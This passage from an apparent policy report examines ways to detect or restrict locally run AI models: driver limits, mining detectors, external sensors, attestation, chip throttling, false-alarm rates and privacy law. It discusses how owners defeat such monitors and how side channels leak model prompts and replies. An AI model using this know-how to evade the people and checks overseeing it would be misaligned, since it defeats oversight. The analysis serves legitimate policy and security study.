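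Nvidia itself caused the limit's first failure, within about three weeks. In mid-March it released a developer driver containing internal code that removed the limit on some computers. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that a later driver, version 466.27, restored the limit, but this has no effect on computers whose owners keep the old driver.

Mining programs recovered part of the lost speed during 2021. In May 2022 NiceHash, a mining marketplace, released software that it said restored full speed on nearly all the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limit no longer had a purpose.

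The limit therefore lasted about 15 months, and less than that at full strength. Nvidia designed the chip, wrote the driver and had to recognise only one published algorithm. The people trying to defeat the limit controlled their own PCs and could earn up to twice as much from each card if they succeeded.

Halving a chat model's speed would be a much weaker penalty. If Qwen3.5-9B slowed from 20 tokens per second to 10, it would still generate text faster than most people read.

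### Catching hidden mining

Criminals sometimes install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers, which is known as cryptojacking. The owner pays for the electricity and wants the detector to work, so nobody with physical access is trying to defeat it.

In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues used the performance counters in the main processors of two laptops to record 28 kinds of event, such as cache misses, ten times a second for 30 seconds. Half the recordings were of programs mining 11 cryptocurrencies. The rest covered 11 other tasks, including video encoding, a Skype call, a Netflix film and the game *Team Fortress 2*.

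A random forest separated mining from the other tasks with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. Five-second recordings were enough for nearly the same result. However, the same 22 programs appeared in the training and test recordings, and the researchers recorded each program separately. The scores therefore don't measure how often the classifier would wrongly flag an ordinary program that wasn't in its training data.

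When the researchers trained the classifier on one Bitcoin mining program and tested it on another, accuracy was at least 99.7%. Programs that mine the same coin must do the same hashing, so most of the signal stays the same. By contrast, the classifiers described earlier for identifying neural networks often failed when the same network ran in a different framework.

A profile from one laptop worked on another with the same processor, but not on one with a different processor. Gangwal and colleagues propose recording signatures for every processor on sale, which they argue is manageable because manufacturers release a limited number each year.

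The classifier could also tell the 11 cryptocurrencies apart with about 99% accuracy on both laptops, but the researchers had left out five others that share an algorithm with one in the set, which made the task easier. Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash use the same algorithm, for example, so the counters would be very unlikely to distinguish them. Fine-tuned copies of a model are hard to identify for the same reason.

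*Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) lists two drawbacks that researchers have found in such detectors. Monitoring the counters can require administrator rights, and a miner can change the readings by working more slowly or running other tasks alongside. Gangwal and colleagues accept that a miner could do this, but point out that it would reduce the miner's income.

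### A sensor on the outside of the case

MagTracer detects cryptocurrency mining on graphics cards without relying on software on the victim's computer. A $3 magnetic sensor on the side panel picks up the field from the card's power cables, and a small separate computer analyses the signal, so an attacker with full control of the PC can't switch the sensor off.

Mining makes the card's current rise and fall in a regular cycle as it assigns successive batches of attempts to its cores. On a GTX 1080 Ti, this produced a clear peak at about 1,500 cycles per second. The peak was absent when the card rendered graphics, decrypted video, simulated physics or trained a neural network. It also disappeared when the researchers removed either the hashing or the memory lookups from the mining program.

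The frequency of the peak differs between types of card, but the researchers could estimate it from the card's specifications and the mining algorithm, with an average error of 4.5%. Without the estimate, the average false-positive rate rose from 0.31% to 2.42%.

Xiao, Li and colleagues tested 12 Nvidia cards and two AMD cards, all consumer models. They collected 57,820 one-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 80 tasks, and 36 of those tasks used more than 99% of the card. The false-positive rate was no higher than 0.69% on any card, though the AMD cards ran only ten of the 80 tasks. Detection was excellent in most conditions, with two important exceptions:

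| Condition | Mining recordings detected |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on the same type of card | 98.6% on average |
| Unfamiliar mining software, or an unfamiliar currency | At least 98% |
| Sensor 24 centimetres from a metal case | At least 91.5% |
| Trained on a GTX 1080 Ti, tested on 13 other types | 83.3% on average, 49% on the RTX 3070 |
| Demanding game or graphics program running at the same time | Below 50% |

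A demanding game leaves the mining program very little time on the card, so the peak almost vanishes. That isn't a serious problem for catching cryptojackers, who earn little while the game runs and can be caught once it closes. It would matter more to someone trying to find out whether a PC ever runs a particular model.

The sensor also depends on the owner's cooperation. Xiao, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can reach the PC only through the network, but an owner who wanted to hide what the computer was doing could take the sensor off the case.

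### Games that refuse to start

Online games deal differently with owners who control their own machines. A player who alters the game's memory can see through walls or aim perfectly, and the publisher has no physical access to the machine to stop it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) notes that many games use a PC's Trusted Platform Module to prevent cheating. Riot Games has required one for *Valorant* on Windows 11 since 2021, along with Secure Boot, a setting that lets a PC start only system software with an approved signature. Electronic Arts requires Secure Boot for *Battlefield 6*, released in 2025.

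These checks make it harder to load a cheat before Windows starts, but they don't recognise cheating. The game's own anti-cheat program would have trouble finding a cheat loaded that early. If the game also requires attestation, the publisher's server can turn away a player whose PC doesn't send a valid report.

The arrangement works because players need the publisher's server to play a match, and they can't alter that server, though they can alter every program on their own PC. Nvidia had nothing comparable to withhold, since its customers already owned the cards and could mine without its permission.

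Honest players can fail the checks too. A PC may be too old to have the right chip, or its owner may have turned Secure Boot off to use another operating system. *Valorant* and *Battlefield 6* don't run on Linux, which also excludes anyone using the standard software on a Steam Deck, a handheld gaming PC. In each case the publisher knows only that the player's machine doesn't meet the requirements.

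Publishers often announce how many cheating attempts they have blocked, but readers can't tell from that count how many succeeded. A signed report about the PC doesn't cover a second device, such as a computer that reads the screen and moves the mouse.

An equivalent check for neural networks would need to be tied to some service that the owner can't do without. Companies can do this with email or shared files, by refusing a laptop access until it proves that it started properly and has the required security software. Somebody running Qwen3.5-9B offline at home needs no such service. The publisher of a runtime such as llama.cpp could add a check, but owners could compile the runtime without it.

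Phones come closer to a general check. CNAS gives the iPhone as an example of hardware that prevents people from installing unauthorised apps. But an authorised chat app such as IRIS can still run whichever model the user downloads. Apple could require apps to declare each model they load and remove apps that don't, but its reviewers would have to notice the violations.

### Chips that slow down chosen work

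Nvidia's driver had to recognise mining before it could slow it down. Some newer research skips recognition and looks for parts of a chip that language models need much more than other programs do. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, using a simulation of an A100, a data-centre chip. They wanted to give a trusted authority a way to slow an AI system that had become dangerous without shutting down everything else on the chip.

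Reading a prompt and writing an answer depend on different parts of the memory system. Reading reuses a lot of data from the L2 cache, which all the chip's cores share, so cutting that cache to an eighth of its size made reading 80% slower but barely affected writing. Writing involves a lot of waiting for memory, so making the cache respond eight times more slowly cut writing speed by 80% but reading speed by only 3%.

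The extra circuits would be tiny. The largest of the four proposed mechanisms needs about 10,700 flip-flops, each of which stores a single bit. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, which is about 57 microseconds at the A100's 1,410 megahertz. (The paper gives roughly 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip.)

The researchers ran six other programs from CUDA Samples, Nvidia's collection of demonstration programs, covering scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. Most slowed down far less than the language-model work. One exception was a physics simulation that, like prompt reading, makes heavy use of the fast memory inside each core. When they switched off some of the cores instead, nearly everything slowed down.

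This is fairly good evidence that a chip could slow language models more than some other software. It is weaker evidence about games, because none of the six programs was a game, and games also rely on a graphics card's cache. The writing tests also assumed a server answering 128 requests at once, whereas someone chatting at home sends one at a time, so the balance between arithmetic and waiting could be different.

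The method doesn't distinguish between models. Ma and colleagues estimated its effect on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B by adding up the simulated running times of their main operations, and all three slowed in much the same way. These models differ greatly in size and design, so two versions of Qwen3.5-9B would almost certainly slow alike.

The chip also needs a signal telling it when to slow down, which the researchers leave to others. They suggest a cryptographically signed command from a trusted authority, or a future on-chip circuit that could classify a model's behaviour. On a home computer, the authority would still need to detect what the owner was running before sending the command.

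A manufacturer would not need a signal if it made the slowdown permanent. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, an earlier paper from Princeton, describes how rules could specify gaming chips that are inherently limited at AI work. Capping only a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed is imprecise, because chips with the same cap can run language models at quite different speeds. Adding limits on other parts of the design made the range of predicted speeds up to 42.4 times narrower.

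A card designed to be bad at neural networks wouldn't need to recognise anything, but it would slow permitted models as much as forbidden ones. It might also make games worse unless it made an exception for DLSS, which uses AI to sharpen images drawn at a lower resolution. Wuebbling promoted DLSS as a gaming feature when he announced the mining limit.

Some users could also tolerate an 80% cut. If the A100 result held for a home card, Qwen3.5-9B would drop from 20 tokens per second to 4, a little slower than most people read. That would be a nuisance in conversation but would hardly matter to someone who left the model working overnight.

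### Why mining is easier to recognise than a model

Training is the AI workload most similar to mining. Both repeat a regular cycle for hours, and slowing either one down to hide it reduces the amount of work done. Rahman and Tajdari's training detector was nearly as accurate as the mining detectors, but none of these detectors had to distinguish between thousands of similar models.

Games are easier still, because the publisher has an exact copy of the program and controls the servers it connects to, so it can treat any unexpected change as suspicious. A model's developer can't do the same for an open-weight model, which people are free to modify.

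Miners have much less freedom to change their software than people who run neural networks. Every computer on the Bitcoin network checks each solution, so a miner who altered one step of the hashing would earn nothing. A new cryptocurrency has to publish its algorithm before anyone can mine it, which, as Gangwal and colleagues point out, gives detector makers time to record its signature. Somebody who quantizes Qwen3.5-9B or trains it on their own files still has a useful model, and doesn't have to tell anyone it exists.

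## How many false alarms would a detector raise across millions of devices?

Most of the accuracy figures in earlier sections come from tests in which the detector's target was common. For instance, the rates that Rahman and Tajdari published for their training detector imply that a little over half of their 30-second windows contained training. The target would probably be rare on home computers, so most alarms could be false even if the detector worked as well as it did in the laboratory.

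### Why most alarms can be wrong

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses a medical test to explain the problem. The test is right 99% of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who don't, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it also wrongly flags about 10,000 healthy people.

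For devices, the calculation needs the detector's recall, its false-positive rate, and the prevalence, which is the share of devices that really are doing the targeted thing:

share of alarms that are true = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The top of the fraction represents the true alarms, and the bottom represents all alarms.

As an illustration, suppose someone checks 100 million devices once each, and one in 10,000 is training a neural network. Suppose also that the detector has the recall (98.9%) and false-positive rate (3.06%) that Rahman and Tajdari reported. The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, and the published rates are for 30-second windows on Nvidia processors, not for whole devices of every kind.

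The detector would catch about 9,890 of the 10,000 devices that were training. It would also wrongly flag 3.06% of the other 99.99 million, or about 3.06 million devices. Only about one in 310 alarms would be true. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 300 people working for a year.

The detector would still classify 97% of the devices correctly. But a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of them correctly, so accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when its target is rare.

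The same detector does much better where the target is common:

| Devices doing the targeted thing | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in a million | 0.003% |

The rows near the top of the table apply to an investigator who has good reason to suspect a particular machine, and those near the bottom apply to someone screening the public.

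At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half the alarms to be true, some 300 times lower than 3.06%. Even perfect recall would add only 110 true alarms. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) puts the false-positive rate of most machine-learning detectors of computer intrusions at around 1%, with rare exceptions at around 0.1%.

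Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability of training, so its user could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability before raising one, but would then miss more training. Their data are too limited to show whether the false alarm rate could get down to 0.01%. They had roughly 12,000 windows without training, and a detector with that rate would wrongly flag about one of them. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take at least about 30,000 independent tests, with no false alarms.

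### Checking more than once

A monitor would check each device repeatedly, and each check could raise a false alarm. The current-based monitor that Kimpson tested on a data-centre chip raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a million devices would produce about 114,000 false alarms an hour.

A rate calculated from one alarm is very uncertain. Even if home devices behaved exactly like that chip, the true figure could plausibly be from about 3,000 to 630,000 false alarms an hour. The result also depends on the settings. When Kimpson tried other thresholds and alarm rules on the same recordings, the monitor raised up to four false alarms while the chip was idle and up to two while it was generating text.

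Kimpson's monitor required three flagged windows out of five before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, this rule would cut a false-positive rate of 3.06% to about 0.03%. But errors usually have a cause that lasts. If a video editor looks like training for 30 seconds, it will probably look like training for the next 30 too, and the rule would then remove very few false alarms.

The rule suited the errors in Kimpson's recordings of text generation. The software wrongly flagged only the first window of a run, so the errors never came close together. They might come closer together at home, where people start and stop programs all day.

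### Why homes are harder than laboratories

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. More than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without addressing the limits of those tests in practice. In 90%, the data did not fully represent the real problem.

Arp and colleagues used two detectors of malicious Android apps to show how much the source of the data can matter. When the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores, one detector caught 96.4% of the malicious apps. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%, although its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address play.google.com had been one of the strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned which store an app came from. A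 detector trained on a few laboratory computers could similarly learn to recognise their driver version instead of the neural network they are running.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse a computer's own legitimate tools. On real commands, it raised far more false alarms than the researchers expected, which they attributed to the rarity of attacks.

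Homes have a much wider range of hardware and software than any of the studies tested. For example, identifying networks from kernel profiles was much less accurate on unfamiliar cards. Mistaking another network for the target causes a false alarm. Signals can also drift on a single machine. With the same threshold, Kimpson's software flagged 0.1% of the idle windows recorded one day and 9% of those recorded the next.

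Rahman and Tajdari don't mention any games among their non-AI runs, although games are among the heaviest jobs a home graphics card does. If games resemble training, the false-positive rate on gaming PCs could be far above 3.06%. The rate could be lower on computers that are idle most of the day.

People also use home models in short bursts. At 20 tokens per second, a 100-token answer takes five seconds, so a detector that reads the card once a second gets only five readings. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was still 98.15% accurate with five-second windows. However, their runs lasted nearly three minutes on average, and they excluded the few with under five readings.

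Finally, new models appear constantly. A copy of Hugging Face's *Models* page from 28 October 2026 lists 3,192,960 models. According to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026), public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba, which develops Qwen, puts the total at more than 300,000, so the number of derived models is uncertain.

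Many versions of a model are harmless fine-tuned or quantized copies. Suppose the target is one harmful version of Qwen3.5-9B and the detector recognises only architectures. It would flag nearly everyone who ran any version of Qwen3.5-9B, no matter how accurately it distinguished that model from Llama in tests.

### How steady are performance counters?

Some detectors rely on performance counters, which can give different numbers for the same program. *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019), the main study of this problem, lists several causes, including operating system activity, other programs running at the same time, and differences between the tools that read the counters. Variations of only 1% to 5% can spoil a detector that relies on small differences. Only four of the 41 security papers reviewed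 in the study acknowledged the issue, and none corrected for it.

Some errors are much larger. In one test on Intel processors, a program used a repeated instruction to store data a million times, and the counter recorded 253 instructions.

A processor core's event counts also include every program it runs. Unless the monitoring software saves the counts each time the core switches programs, they get mixed up. Das and colleagues recorded one malicious program that was switched in and out 11,735 times in a minute, and they estimate that this mixing spoiled about 15% of its measurements. Separating the counts improved their classifier's identification of program types by about 8 percentage points on average.

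They also tested a published method for catching attacks that string together fragments of a program's own code. When the processor was more than 60% busy, the method raised 79 correct alerts and 2,019 false ones. They concluded that counters were too fragile to be the only evidence for the security uses they studied.

Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters*, retested this method on 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs. Unlike many earlier researchers, they tested only on programs that weren't in the training data. More than 20% of the alarms were false, even though half the programs were malicious. They calculated that such a detector would flag 264 programs in a default installation of Windows 7 as malware.

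Part of the difficulty is that processors can count hundreds of kinds of event but have only a few registers to count them with, usually between four and ten per core. When software requests more events than that, it has to count them in turns and estimate what it missed. *BayesPerf* (Banerjee and Kalbarczyk, 2021) found an average error of 58% when 35 events shared the registers of an Intel processor. Its correction, which uses known relationships between events, reduced the average error across its tests from 40.1% to 7.6%, but can't supply counters that a processor lacks. Of two closely related Intel designs, one offers 400 programmable events and the other 1,623.

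Later work is more optimistic about some uses of hardware counters. *HPCCFA* (2026) uses only events whose counts are the same each time the same code runs, such as completed instructions, and excludes cache misses, which vary. *R5Detect* (2024) found no overcounting in its own tests on RISC-V, an open processor design. It agrees that security shouldn't depend on counters alone but argues against dismissing them completely.

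All this evidence concerns main processors, and counters on graphics cards may be steadier or less steady. Kernel profiles identified networks perfectly on a familiar card, which suggests that some of its counters give consistent readings, at least when nothing else is running.

### Exact file matches

Comparing file hashes avoids nearly all false alarms. Even across 100 million devices, an accidental match would be practically impossible. Drivers, background programs and short bursts of use don't affect the result, because the software compares files rather than measuring activity.

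A hash list misses altered copies of a model. Suppose 10,000 of 100 million devices have a particular model, but only a third of those 10,000 have a copy whose hash is on the list. The list would find about 3,300 of them and miss the rest, but practically every alarm would be a real match.

False alarms could still come from mistakes in the list. For example, if someone added the search model that comes with LM Studio, the detector would flag large numbers of people who had only installed the program. Deleting that one entry would stop those alarms, whereas the 3.06 million false alarms in the earlier example could have thousands of different causes.

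## What would monitoring cost in privacy?

Comparing file hashes raises almost no false alarms, but it requires a program to read people's files. Methods that never open a file reveal less about which model a device is running, but they sometimes reveal at least as much about its user.

### What each method collects

| Method | What the observer needs | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| File scan | Permission to read the disk | Documents, photos and saved conversations |
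| Memory search | Permission to read other programs' memory | Prompts and replies that are still in memory |
| Telemetry once a second | A program on the device | When, how long and how hard somebody uses the machine |
| Sensor outside the device | A place close enough to the home or the computer | Activity inside the home, including that of people who never agreed to it |
| Attestation | A device that answers requests | Which chip signed the report, and what software it loaded |
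| Checking the model's replies | The prompt and the reply | The conversation itself |

A scanner looking for renamed model files has to open every file on the disk, often including saved conversations, even if it reports only the matches. Copies of conversations can also stay in memory. When Ibrahim and colleagues cleared the memory after each request, some of the text remained.

Telemetry contains no files or text, but at nine readings a second, each device produces 777,600 readings a day. The power readings alone would show when somebody starts work and how late they stay up.

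An attestation report can act as a serial number. If a computer's security chip used the same key to sign reports for two companies, the companies could compare records and see that they were dealing with the same machine.

### Do workload signals carry content?

Rahman and Tajdari point out that their nine readings involve no access to code, weights or training data. But a processor's activity can depend on the text or picture it is working on, so an observer can sometimes infer the content from the activity.

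Four studies have done this with models running on local hardware. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) used cache timing. *Shape and Substance* (Hadad, 2026) used running time and cache activity to study models that interpret images. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) measured radio emissions.

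| Study | Hardware and observer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Intel desktops; an ordinary program on the same computer | Recovered replies scored 98.7% for similarity in meaning to the originals, and prompts 98.0% |
| Weiss and colleagues | A laptop and a desktop; an ordinary program on the same computer | Between 57% and 93% of full text replies recovered with the same meaning |
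| Hadad | An Intel desktop; an ordinary program on the same computer | The picture's shape every time, and its type 84% of the time from four synthetic types |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | A Raspberry Pi 5; a probe against the circuit board | 97.2% accuracy in choosing among 50 known words |

The similarity scores in the first row overstate how accurately the prompts were recovered. On one set of long prompts, the recovered text matched only 32% of the characters but scored 92% for similarity in meaning. When Gao and colleagues guessed the prompts from the recovered replies, without using direct evidence about them, their guesses scored 91.5%. The replies were recovered more accurately, with 94.8% of characters correct on average.

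The Gao study's method needed a program that could open the model file and a model that ran a particular step on the main processor. The researchers say popular applications do this by default, and they recovered text from nine of the ten they tested with a graphics card, including LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp. Weiss and colleagues reply that the leak disappears when the whole model fits in the graphics card's memory.

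Their own method avoids that condition, but it gave weaker results in more realistic tests. On a recent Intel processor, it recovered the meaning of 32% to 38% of opening passages. On OpenClaw, a popular assistant that can act on its owner's files and accounts, it recovered 30%. The spying program also had to study the particular running copy of the model beforehand, and repeat this whenever the model restarted.

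Hadad's 84% looks less striking given the pictures' shapes. Two of the four types were always portrait and the other two always square, so an observer who knew only the shape could guess the type correctly half the time. On an AMD processor with a larger cache, an observer could no longer detect the content but could still detect the shape. The Intel machine took about 111 seconds to process a square picture and about 49 to process a portrait one, because the model cuts the two shapes into different numbers of pieces. Even a monitor that took one reading a second could detect that difference.

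The Raspberry Pi result depends on laboratory conditions. The researchers fixed the processor's speed, worded the prompts so that the target word always came second in the reply, and collected 2,415 recordings of each word. For words that weren't in the training data, the right one was among the top 100 of 128,256 candidates 67% of the time. Their classifier also tended to be confident when given a recording of an unfamiliar medical word, so an observer might learn that the conversation was about health without learning the word.

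Alhalawani and colleagues used the model's published weights to rank the whole vocabulary, so here too an observer who knows which model is running is closer to reading the conversation.

Timing can also reveal prompts over a network. Ibrahim and colleagues studied llama.cpp servers that save time by reusing work when two prompts begin with the same words. A client connecting over the internet could tell with perfect accuracy, from the delay alone, whether the server had already processed a given opening. This affects people who share a server, not someone running a model only for themselves.

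### The case for coarse readings

These studies used much finer signals than a telemetry monitor would collect. At 20 tokens a second, each of the monitor's one-second averages would cover about 15 words, and dozens of different sentences would produce nearly the same number. It is very unlikely that anyone could reconstruct a conversation from nine such averages a second, but nobody in these studies tried it with readings this coarse.

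The most reassuring experiment is in *RouteScan*, by Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026). On two workstation cards, the RTX A6000 and RTX 5880, they recorded how much work each expert in a mixture-of-experts model did while the model read a prompt. They then tried to recover invented medical prompts from the recordings, but got none of the exact names, dates, conditions or other sensitive details.

The recordings still gave a weak clue to whether a prompt concerned cancer, with an AUC of 0.746 (0.5 is guessing) on types of request that were not in the training data. In the same test, they no longer gave clues to how severe or recent an illness was.

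However, Lv and colleagues built the system to catch harmful prompts, and it separated them from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.91 on unfamiliar collections of prompts. The signal therefore carries some information about a prompt's content, even if it can't reveal names. An operator that can train a detector for requests about weapons could also train one for requests about abortion or trade unions, though how accurate it would be is unknown.

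Home computers also report a card's total power draw. The A100 experiment in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* recorded that reading every 20 milliseconds while the card answered later, harmless requests, and used it to guess the ages of 60 invented users. The guesses were off by 9.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the typical age. In a more controlled version, the error fell to 7.8 years.

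The leak was small, and it took more than five minutes of repeated requests for each user. The useful signal was a shift of about a second in when the card finished its work, so once-a-second readings would blur much of it. Slower readings therefore protect the content of conversations, but they do little to hide the owner's habits, because working hours show up just as clearly in one reading a minute.

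### Designs that collect less

A monitor could analyse the readings on the device itself and send out only the result. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, for example, could run on the owner's computer, report "training" or "not training", and then delete the readings. The owner would have to trust the program to do only this, and a false alarm would still report an innocent person.

Another approach is to collect information about a population without learning about any individual. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, designed to help chip makers learn how people use their graphics cards. Owners choose whether to join. The software measures one kernel in every 10,000, which slowed applications by 0.045% on average. It then builds a histogram, which counts how many measurements fall into each range.

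The software encrypts each histogram and sends it through Tor, a network that hides where a message came from. The encryption lets a server add up numbers it can't read. For a count c, the encrypted value is

Enc(c) = gᶜ × rⁿ mod n²

where g and n are public and r is a new random number each time. Multiplying two encrypted values gives an encryption of their sum:

Enc(a) × Enc(b) = Enc(a + b)

If one card reports three kernels in a range and another reports five, the server multiplies the two encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted eight. It passes the totals to the chip maker, which can decrypt them but never receives the individual reports. This protects users only if the server's operator and the chip maker don't work together. McDougall and colleagues considered adding random noise as a further safeguard, but found that the noise spoiled the measurements.

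To group reports by application, Penrose calculates a fingerprint from a sequence of 10,000 kernels. It matched more than 95% of the 154 applications to the right fingerprint. Developers can disguise a private program by changing the names of its kernels, but Penrose isn't designed to protect public programs, because anyone can run one and calculate its fingerprint. Most people who run models at home use public runtimes and open-weight models, so a server could detect that some participants were running a particular combination of the two, though not which participants. Fine-tuned versions of one model would probably share a fingerprint.

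The researchers tested Penrose on 32 A100 chips and in a simulation of 100,000, but not on gaming cards. It could help estimate how common a kind of model is. It couldn't find the person running a particular model, and somebody with something to hide wouldn't take part.

McDougall and colleagues mention anonymous attestation as one way to stop participants from sending made-up data. The method is part of the standard for the security chips in PCs, and Intel developed its own version. The maker gives each chip a credential tied to a secret key. The chip proves it has a valid credential without showing which one, so the verifier learns only that one of perhaps millions of genuine chips signed the report. A chip can also use a different, fixed pseudonym with each company. A game publisher could then ban a cheater's computer but couldn't use the pseudonym to link it to the cheater's bank account.

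The contents of a report can still identify its sender. Suppose one computer in 1,000 has a certain firmware version, one in 1,000 has a certain driver, and the two are unrelated. Among 100 million computers, only about 100 would have both. Adding the hash of an unusual model could easily narrow those to one. A private report would show only that the software is on the approved list, without naming it.

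### Sensing a home from outside

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court considered whether a signal that leaves a house, in this case heat, is still private. Investigators in a parked car had pointed a thermal imager at a house and found that the garage was unusually warm, because the owner was growing marijuana under lamps. The Court ruled five to four that this was a search, which normally needs a warrant. The rule applies when the government learns details of a home that would once have required going inside, by using technology that the public doesn't generally use.

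The government argued that the imager showed only heat and nothing intimate. The majority answered that in a home "all details are intimate details". The government's argument is close to the claim that workload signals are harmless because they contain no text, and the majority's answer suggests that police would need a warrant to use an antenna like ModelSpy's to find out what a home computer was running. The dissenters thought that heat leaving a building was already public, and a court could say the same about radio waves. The protection might also weaken as sensors become common household products. The constitutional rule restricts only the government, so it doesn't apply to a neighbour or a private company.

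In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the city had replaced its residents' electricity meters with ones that recorded use every 15 minutes. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that collecting this data was also a search, because the pattern of use shows what people are doing at home. It rejected the argument that residents had agreed to share the data by buying electricity, since the city gave them no real choice.

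The court nevertheless allowed the programme because the city wanted the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone, and the benefits were substantial. But the judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. This reasoning would count against a monitor that reads a graphics card every second to find illegal models. It would take 900 readings in the time Naperville's meters took one, and it would exist for law enforcement.

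### Reading information on a device

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, best known for the cookie banners on websites, requires a user's consent before anyone stores information on their device or reads what is already there. Consent is not needed for sending a communication or for anything strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has asked for. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* in 2019 that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data.

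A model's hash is therefore covered even though it doesn't identify anyone. An app checking the model it installed could argue that the check is strictly necessary for its service, but a chip maker collecting hashes to look for forbidden models could not. According to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, the rule still applies to analysis done on the device if the result then leaves the device. Article 15 lets national governments make exceptions by law, for example to prevent crime, if they are necessary and proportionate.

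### Apple's photo scanner

Apple's plan to look for child abuse images, announced in August 2021, is the best-known attempt to check everyone's files on their own devices. Before a photo went to Apple's online storage, the phone would calculate a fingerprint of it and compare that with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple could see the matches only after an account reached about 30, and its staff would then check them before reporting anyone. Apple aimed for less than a one in a trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging an account.

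Child-protection groups supported the plan, and the design revealed much less than searching every photo on a company's servers would. Critics worried mainly about the list. *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a paper by 14 prominent security researchers, argued in October 2021 that governments could require companies to add other material and that users would have no way to tell. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language news digest, summarizes the paper as concluding that the scanning would be bulk interception spread across everybody's devices. Researchers had also quickly produced pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint.

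Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later told a campaign group that scanning for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others.

A scanner for model files would avoid one of these problems. Apple's fingerprints had to match slightly altered pictures, so two different pictures could share a fingerprint, which doesn't happen with exact file hashes. But the critics' main objection still applies. A scanner that can find the Qwen file by its hash can find a leaked government report the same way, and the only change needed is to add the report's hash to its list.

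### Scanning proposals in late 2026

The current EU and UK scanning proposals discussed here matter as precedents because they deal with how far a company or government may go in searching everybody's data for illegal content, though none of them is about neural networks.

The European Commission's 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse, which critics call Chat Control, would have covered encrypted messages. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read those messages, so scanning would have had to happen on them. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026), negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content. A temporary regulation allows companies to scan unencrypted content voluntarily until April 2028.

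The remaining dispute is about whom companies may scan and for what. A German diplomatic cable from 18 November, cited in the Chinese-language digest, lists at least nine governments that want to let companies search for known images, new images and attempts to groom children. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to particular users and known images, and to require approval in advance. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reports that Parliament insists this approval come from a judge.

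Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the plans, says in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against untargeted scanning. On 2 December, six days before the talks were due to finish, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points were still open.

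In the UK, section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse content, including in private messages. While the bill was in Parliament, ministers said that Ofcom would use the power on private messages only when the technology was good enough. In December 2025 the government said that it wanted to make it impossible for children in the UK to take, share or view nude images, and that it would work with technology companies on this. Software that blocked such images on the phone without reporting anything to anyone would be quite different from Apple's plan.

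### Who pays and who benefits

The case for monitoring is strongest where the harm is serious and no company can notice it. A cloud service can refuse a request for abuse images or report the customer, but a model running offline has no provider to do either. Cloud services also receive every prompt, so a monitor that reported only "training" or "not training" would collect far less information about people than the chatbots many of them already use. Lv and colleagues propose their system as a more private alternative to having auditors read users' messages.

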